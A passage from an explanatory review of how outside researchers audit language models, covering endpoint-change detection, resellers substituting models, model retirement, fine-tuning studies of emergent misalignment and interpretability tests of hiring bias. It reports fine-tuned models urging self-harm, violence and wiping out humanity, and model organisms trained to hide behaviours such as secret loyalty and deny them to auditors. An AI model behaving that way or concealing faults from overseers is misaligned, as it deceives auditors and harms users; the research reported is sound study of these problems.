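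To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. It did less well with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the model much less. An altered model produced a larger S than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

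The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They used a much stricter rule than in the laboratory, counting a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The S of 0.07 in the example is far below 1.0, so the endpoints may well have had many smaller changes too.

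Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The company that runs such a model can alter it or the software around it, even though the weights are public. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints had a change large enough to count. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

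The main limit is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Companies can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring requests to GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, though that would raise the yearly cost to only about $1.70 at most. A company that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the "x" requests and keep answering them as before, much as Meta reportedly cleaned up the results of searches that regulators ran.

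### Tracking text alone

Chauvin and colleagues found a way to detect small changes to a model from its text output alone, using prompts they call border inputs. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time. Border inputs are the few for which two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny fluctuations in the computation decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time.

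To find border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each and keep the ones that produce different answers. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference, and for later checks they send five border inputs three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples of one prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, and this will happen for all five prompts in about one check in a thousand. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

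Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. An auditor who was testing the Mistral model that week and didn't read the changelog would have combined answers from two models.

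All 131 endpoints were cheap, so this success rate may not apply to the companies' flagship models. The method also works best at temperature zero, which some recent endpoints don't allow.

Neither method shows what changed or whether it affects bias, such as the callback gap. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study left the probabilities the same and apparently altered only how the endpoint wrote its tokens. An alarm is still a good reason to repeat an audit.

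### Resellers that may serve a different model

Some researchers use shadow APIs because official access can be expensive or unavailable in their country. Shadow APIs are unofficial resellers that claim to serve a company's model without documenting where the answers come from. OpenRouter is not one, because it discloses where it sends requests.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the public code of papers from two large 2024 conferences for shadow APIs. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of these (23%) used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same addresses elsewhere, they identified 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

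Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the advertised one. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official version.

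The table lists the 11 mismatches. Zhang and colleagues refer to the three resellers as A, E and H.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Reseller | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Small open-weight model from another developer |
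| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same developer, without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Same developer, apparently an earlier version |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E | Same developer, newer |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Same developer, larger |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Same developer, larger |

Only some of these mismatches look like fraud. A reseller could save money by answering with GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, but would probably lose money by serving GPT-5 to customers who had paid for GPT-5-mini. Matches with a larger model than the customer paid for are more likely to be errors in the fingerprint or in the reseller's routing.

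The GPT-5 case is also unclear. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems, so a small model is very unlikely to have answered most of them. The resellers may have sent only part of their traffic to a small model, or they may have altered GPT-5's settings in a way that caused a false fingerprint match.

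Zhang and colleagues measured the tool's error rate on six endpoints they built. It raised a false alarm in 3% of tests on endpoints that served the advertised model, and it missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so ordinary error doesn't explain 11 alarms. But the check covered only three advertised models, not including GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

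### A correct fingerprint and wrong answers

The largest fall in quality happened at three resellers' endpoints, all of which matched the fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the model scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model but cut its reasoning to save money. The resellers' scores were within a point of each other, so a common cause seems likely, perhaps a shared supplier or software that cut answers short.

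Resellers can distort tests of harm too. Zhang and colleagues used four techniques for getting models to comply with harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one technique, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and between 0.67 and 0.68 through the resellers. An auditor who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. With a different technique, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller than through the official API, but both scores were low (0.04 and 0.02).

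A fingerprint that matches another model makes substitution more likely, but doesn't prove it or show that the reseller intended to deceive anyone. Even if the fingerprint matches the advertised model, the endpoint may be using the wrong settings or may serve a different model later. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference copy may mistake a legitimate difference in how a provider runs the model for a substitution.

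Partial substitution is especially hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 fingerprinting queries. If a reseller sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, there is an 8% chance that none of the 24 queries would reach it. If the reseller sends 1%, the chance is 79%. Even if a few queries reach the substitute, the endpoint may still pass because of the other answers.

Sending even a small share of requests to a different model can change the result of a bias audit, because the measured callback gap is a weighted average of the two models' gaps. In the hiring audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of −0.14 points and Llama-3.1-8B a gap of −3.01. If a reseller sold access to GPT-5.4-mini but sent a fifth of the requests to Llama, the auditor would measure a gap of about −0.71 points, about five times GPT-5.4-mini's actual gap.

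Newer tests are designed to detect substitution by resellers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the official version answers consistently and a cheaper model often gets wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute, provided the auditor has already profiled that substitute. Resellers may learn to pass such tests, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) already cites research on spoofing fingerprints.

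Auditors can avoid the problem by querying the official API. If they can't, Zhang and colleagues suggest working with a co-author in a supported country or using an open-weight model.

### Models that no longer exist

Companies also retire models, usually on a date they announce in advance. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract model names from biomedical abstracts. They analysed 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers from January 2022 to March 2026. Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions. In 41.6% of all mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it.

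Developers retire some models before papers about them come out. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that mention it, 57 appeared after its retirement.

The two-year window understates the loss because it leaves out older papers. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which together account for 42% of the mentions, for retirement on 23 October 2026. If companies keep to the dates that Wolfrath and colleagues list, models that account for at least 54% of the mentions will have been retired by the end of 2026.

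Most of these papers applied a model to a medical task rather than auditing it, and a finding can hold up even if nobody can rerun the original model. Retirement still limits audits, even though a retired model no longer screens job applicants. A critic who suspects that the prompts caused the result can no longer try different ones. Progress also becomes harder to measure. If a new audit with a better method finds a smaller gap in the successor, nobody can run that method on the old model to see how much of the improvement is real.

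### Trying to rerun published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments with commercial models. They reviewed 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, and 69 of the papers used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those 69 appeared to provide complete code and data, but only five could be run. They ran the experiments from each of the five up to 30 times and partly reproduced two of the studies, but could not fully reproduce any.

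In one of the failures, the original paper reported tests of GPT-4 and other models on translating programs between languages, with a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. Angermeir and colleagues got between about 46% and 55%. The paper did not specify which snapshot of GPT-4 was used, so they had to choose one. The difference may come from the snapshot, the code or something else, but the published record doesn't have enough detail to tell.

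Retired models affected five of the 18 studies, while six had missing files and six had problems with the versions of other software. Angermeir and colleagues identify retirement as the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Even researchers who publish complete code can't keep a company's model running.

Conferences award badges to papers whose code and data pass a review, but these badges are poor evidence that an experiment will still run. About a year after the review, half the papers with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and likewise found that badges often show that materials exist but don't guarantee they work.

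Open weights help only if the researcher keeps a copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Of the 15 models named anywhere in the study, ten were gone by 17 August 2026. A researcher can often still download the weights of a withdrawn model, but as the Llama tests showed, a local copy may not give the same answers as the service did.

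### What a paper should record

Few papers record enough detail to identify the model they tested. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed, eight named no specific model and only 29 stated the temperature. Ten of the 18 papers with the most complete materials still left out the model's exact version. The table combines the details that Angermeir and colleagues often found missing with recommendations from Wolfrath, Zhang, Sarkar and their colleagues.

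| What to record | Detail | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, not "GPT-4o" | To know which snapshot answered |
| Endpoint and seller | The full address, and whether it is official or a reseller | To judge the risk of substitution |
| Dates | The first and last day of queries to each model | To compare with changelogs, known faults and retirement dates |
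| Settings | Temperature, reasoning, output limit, system prompt and complete prompts | To send the same requests again |
| Raw answers | Every reply, with the model name returned, token counts, response time and any log probabilities | To check or redo the analysis after the model has gone |
| Probe results | The same short test before, during and after the study | To see whether the model changed along the way |
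| Weights | For an open-weight model, an archived copy and the numerical precision used | To run the same model again |

Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the probes daily or every few thousand requests. In an audit the size of Gao, Jiang and Yan's, which sent 48,048 requests to each model, probing after every 2,000 requests would mean 24 checks. If the model changed between two checks, the auditor could analyse the earlier and later answers separately instead of discarding the whole audit. One-token probes would add almost nothing to the cost.

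Raw answers matter most for closed models, because they may be all that remains after a provider withdraws a model. Sarkar had saved 293 complete outputs and could recheck the study's conclusions after the service withdrew half of the ranked models. The recheck did not support most of those conclusions. For example, the ranking reliably identified the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. Sarkar could not have discovered this from the summary scores alone. No one can now collect the extra samples that might show which model was most consistent, because the original models are gone.

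## Fine-tuning services and open-weight models

Outside researchers can do more than query a model. Some companies have let customers fine-tune a closed model and query the result, and anyone with the hardware can retrain an open-weight model and read or change its activations. This work can help explain why a model treats groups differently, which the model's answers alone rarely do. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and a mechanism that researchers find in an open-weight model may not exist in a closed one.

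### Training a model that stays with the company

To fine-tune a closed model, a researcher uploads a file of examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. The company screens the file against its rules and trains a private copy of the model on it. The researcher receives a new model name to use in API requests. The weights stay on the company's servers, so the researcher can query the tuned model but can't inspect it, copy it or keep it running after the company shuts it down.

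The company also controls much of the training. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's service choose the training settings for GPT-4.1 but chose the settings for two open-weight models themselves. In one experiment, they trained models on random answers to the question of which of two news summaries the model had written. This triggered OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4.1, while they could train the open-weight models without anyone's approval.

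Fine-tuning matters to auditors partly because ordinary customers use it too. An employer might fine-tune a model on its past hiring decisions, for example, and auditors who queried only the original model would not learn how the tuned one treats applicants.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known finding from OpenAI's fine-tuning service is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and then asked it about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told some users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight Qwen model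 with 32 billion parameters.

How often misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the difference in scores between the insecure and secure versions, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

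GPT-4o showed the effect again. Each open-weight model went through the training twice with different random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap both times. Three others showed it once and seven never did. The effect was much more common with a dataset of reckless medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it scored significantly worse. Part of that decline is probably the behaviour the models were trained on, since the test includes sentences about people's safety.

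Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on the insecure code, and alignment fell in all of them. They trained the two GPT models through OpenAI's API and the two Qwen models through Tinker, a fine-tuning service for open-weight models. The table gives average alignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the secure score minus the insecure score.

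| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Fine-tuning on secure code lowered the scores of the Qwen models but not those of the GPT models. This difference could come from the models or from the training method, because OpenAI's service adjusted all the weights of the GPT models, while Costa and Vicente used LoRA, a lighter method, on Qwen.

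Open weights let researchers see when the effect appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight copies of each open-weight model as it trained. A fifth of the way through one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task, and its alignment did not yet differ significantly from the secure version's. Its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping at the last copy without a significant effect would have kept at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. Some of these copies may still have been slightly misaligned, since a small effect can fail to reach significance.

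OpenAI's service did not provide copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so the researchers could only train it again with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They cut the rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The result supports their view that too much training causes the problem, but it doesn't show when during training GPT-4o began to change.

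None of this establishes that such training makes a model discriminate. Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single overall rate of misbehaviour, but Domingues and colleagues scored discrimination separately from seven other behaviours, such as deception and flattery, across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. An auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning has affected a hiring tool therefore has to test its hiring decisions directly.

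### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. For the remaining customers, new training ends on 6 January 2027.

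Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. That date has already come for the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI scheduled for removal on 23 October 2026.

A newcomer who doubts the GPT-4o results can therefore no longer repeat the training, and from January nobody will be able to through the public service. OpenAI also apparently never offered its newest flagship models for fine-tuning there. Tagade and colleagues describe GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as the largest frontier model that the public could fine-tune through the service.

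Researchers can still fine-tune very large models without owning the hardware, as Costa and Vicente did with Qwen. But this works only for models whose developers have released the weights. Researchers studying the leading American companies' closed models can fine-tune an open-weight model as a substitute, but they can't fine-tune the closed models this way.

### Finding race and sex inside a model

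With open weights, an auditor can also examine what happens between the prompt and the answer. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in these lists. For example, the numbers shift in opposite directions for text about a man and text about a woman. If an auditor removes the direction for race and the callback gap shrinks, the model was probably using race, or something close to it, in its decisions.

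Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring decisions by four open-weight models from Google's Gemma family and the French company Mistral. They began with an ordinary paired audit, varying the names on real information technology résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in all four models.

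Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but the gaps remained when they deleted it.

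The models' stated reasons didn't show that demographic signals had affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of these cases. An auditor who read the reasoning without comparing the paired résumés would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the open-weight models:

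1. Run the model on a separate set of invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few very large numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length one. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
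4. While the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint along u and leave everything at right angles to u alone.
5. Do the same for sex, at every layer and every token, and measure the hiring decisions again.

For a single direction, step 4 is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

where v·u is the position of v along u. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with v = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The position of v along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, so v is one unit too far along. Subtracting one u gives v′ = (4.4, −0.8), whose position along u is exactly 2. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so moving along one direction leaves nearly all the other information in place.

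This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge of academic subjects, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The most informative test used résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university of similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. An outside audit could not have shown whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the universities. Intervening on the race direction, which was derived from different texts, removed most of this gap too. That makes race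 a much more likely explanation, although the direction may also carry information about traits correlated with race, such as social class.

Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often failed to infer a user's race from a name, so a gap of zero in a name audit could mean either that the model treats users of different races equally or that it missed the cue. An auditor with a model's weights can address this by checking whether a name moves the activations along the direction that represents race.

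Karvonen and Marks could not test the cause of the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because they had only black-box access to those models. Their prompts also usually left out a detailed job description, so even this more realistic audit differs from real screening.

### When internal tools find more than questions

Researchers can also add a concept to a model's activations and see how its decision changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) removed explicit mentions of race or sex from prompts where possible. They then shifted the activations in small steps from one end of a concept to the other, such as from White to Black, and fitted a line through the results. The slope measures how much the decision depends on the concept.

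One of their tasks was to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single quoted remark. The table compares four ways of measuring racial bias in the conviction rate. The prompt either gave the remark in African American or standard English, or stated the defendant's race. For steering, the researchers derived the race direction either from texts in the two dialects or from texts about racial identity. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

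| Model | Dialect in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because all eight steering results have the same sign. Steering does seem to detect an association that the prompts mostly miss. But two internal measures can agree without showing how a model would treat a real defendant, and nobody adjusts the model's activations in a real case. The two results for Saul-7B also differ by a factor of four, which the researchers attribute mainly to the two directions coming from different layers.

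They do offer some evidence that steering reveals a real risk. When they put stronger hints of a person's sex in the prompts, the bias they measured from outside moved closer to the steering result. Steering is probably more useful for showing auditors where to look than for estimating how many people a model treats unfairly.

Auditing tools are hard to compare when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, so some researchers plant a fault and test which tools can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

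With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts. One of these had the target continue raw text and raised success to 58.0%. Another wrote the beginning of the target's answer and reached 51.6%. Internal tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, and steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the investigator didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

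Sheshadri and colleagues classify the best tools as black-box, but these tools need more control than many companies allow. To have a model continue raw text, for example, an auditor must leave out the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, but chat APIs usually add them automatically. Open weights can therefore help even auditors who don't examine a model's internal activations.

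The results for planted demographic bias depend on the bias. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give Asian patients lower doses, to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women or to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor then tried to identify the bias, and a judge scored its description from 1 to 5. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. Conversation alone worked best on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias.

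*Pando* (2026) found a similar pattern. Questioning the models worked at least as well as every internal method when they explained their decisions faithfully, but gradient-based methods did better when the explanations were missing or misleading. Hiring probably falls into the second case, since Karvonen and Marks found that biased models never mentioned race or sex in their reasons.

All three comparisons used faults that researchers had trained into the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arose naturally. The audits by Karvonen and Marks and by Cyberey and colleagues studied natural bias, but these audits can't give a success rate because nobody knows the true extent of that bias.

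### Computing costs and shared facilities

Studying the internals of the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, Qwen3.5-397B occupies about 794 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

Many researchers have therefore worked on much weaker models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveys 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% covered only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Small models have improved a great deal in the two years since the survey, but the size of the largest models is still an obstacle.

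The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets many researchers share one running copy of a model. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations, much as they would for a model on their own machine. NDIF's software, NNsight, turns the code into a list of operations, each assigned to a point in the model's computation, and sends the list to a server that already has the model loaded. The server carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

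In one demonstration, changing three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B made it complete "The truth is the" with "lie". A researcher can run the same experiment on a remote model by changing one setting in the code. An auditor could use this system to repeat Karvonen and Marks's test on a model far too large to run in a university laboratory.

NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free, but users need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. They can study only the models that NDIF hosts, which include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. These are older than the models in many current audits. Anyone can install NNsight themselves, but they then have to supply the hardware.

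NDIF draws on a wider American programme of shared computing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024 with computing, data and models. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory also began offering language models on its supercomputers, mainly for analysing data and testing scientific ideas (Collins 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*). Such programmes lower the cost of research on open-weight models, but they don't give researchers access to the weights of closed models.

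NDIF shows that remote access to a model's internals is technically possible. A company could run a similar service for a closed model without handing over the weights. It would have to limit what researchers can save, though, because enough saved values could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

### What fully open models add

Researchers with open weights can show that a model uses race in a decision, but they need the training data to find out where it learned to do so. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an internal study by OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features. The feature that most strongly pushed GPT-4o towards misalignment was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". They searched GPT-4o's training data for the texts that activated this feature most and found quotations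 from morally questionable characters. Outside researchers could not have done this work, because only OpenAI had both the weights and the data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did a similar study from outside in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In four open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them almost eliminated misalignment in the misaligned models. To find where the features came from, they searched a million web documents from a public training corpus, and the strongest matches were stories about villains and domination.

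A match of this kind shows which texts activate a feature, but doesn't prove that those texts created it. With a fully open model such as OLMo, researchers can search the model's own training data, remove the suspect documents, repeat part of the training and see whether the feature still develops. They can also reuse the data in other experiments, as Wang, Bau and Wallace did with the examples that the Allen Institute used to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions.

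Gao, Jiang and Yan suggested that developers' later training had turned a preference for White-coded names into a preference for Black-coded ones. Outsiders can't test this on a closed model because they see only the end result. An auditor could test it on OLMo by running the same 24,024 pairs after each stage of training to see whether and when the gap changes direction. The result would apply to OLMo and the Allen Institute's methods, but OpenAI's training may have worked differently.

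### From open models to closed ones

A finding about an open-weight model is most likely to hold for a closed one if it also appears in several unrelated open models and correctly predicts the closed model's answers. Karvonen and Marks's result partly meets this standard, because the gaps favoured the same groups in four open-weight models, from Google and Mistral, and in three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Adding the alumni groups to résumés sent to the closed models would be a further check. If those models use the same race direction, candidates from Howard and Morehouse should gain in the same settings where Black-coded names do. This result would make a shared mechanism more likely but would not prove it, since different computations can produce the same answer.

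The persona features provide stronger evidence, because researchers have looked inside both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI found a feature for morally questionable characters in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues later found similar ones in four open-weight models. An outsider who had studied only the open models would have been right to expect a similar feature in GPT-4o.

More often, researchers can look inside only the open model. Costa and Vicente suspected that harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had the four models from their main experiment answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 people. After training on insecure code, every model gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o's share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. They then examined Qwen3-235B and found, as they had expected, that its activations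 varied less between characters than before the training.

Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, so more than half of the increase seen after insecure code also appeared after harmless training. This makes the increase weak evidence that the same thing happened inside GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente also measured how stable a model's answers were when it answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. This measure has a similar weakness, because stability across the four models fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

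Findings from open models may not hold for a closed model of a different size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only open models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently. A researcher who could afford to test only their smallest models would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o wouldn't show it. But 200 billion is not a firm threshold, since Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein's reported correlation with size (0.67) also relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published. Size may matter for bias too, since the smaller of the two Llama models in Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring audit had a much larger callback gap than the other.

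Differences in training matter as well. Tagade and colleagues tried to repair misaligned models with further harmless training. In GPT-4.1, all four of their methods cut average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen2.5-32B, teaching the model to recognise its own writing was the weakest of the four. Someone who tested only Qwen might have dismissed a method that works well on GPT-4.1.

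A downloaded model also runs without the filters a company places around a closed product, so an audit of it may find harmful replies that the product would block. The audit may miss faults created by memory or tools added to the product. An auditor cannot learn about these filters or additions by analyzing an open model's internals.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The gap varies by task, and OLMo has matched Grok 4 on some benchmarks. But similar scores don't imply similar internals, and a model as small as OLMo may not show effects that appear only in much larger ones.

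Researchers also rely heavily on a few Chinese developers, as Dunivin's figures for Qwen showed. This dependence seems even greater in research on emergent misalignment. Tagade and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B the standard open-weight model for this work, and their other open-weight model came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Costa and Vicente's open-weight models were all Qwen, and the two open-weight models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect were also Chinese.

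The developer's country may matter little for a general mechanism such as emergent misalignment, since the effect also appears in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may matter more for bias, because a model's response to an American name or dialect depends on the texts it learned from and on what its developer's human raters approved of, and both may differ between Alibaba and OpenAI. The internal studies of hiring and court decisions relied less on Chinese models and mainly used Gemma, Llama and Mistral's models. Even so, an auditor should check that ChatGPT or Claude shows the same pattern in its answers before applying the studies' findings to that product.

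## Training data and usage records that outsiders cannot see

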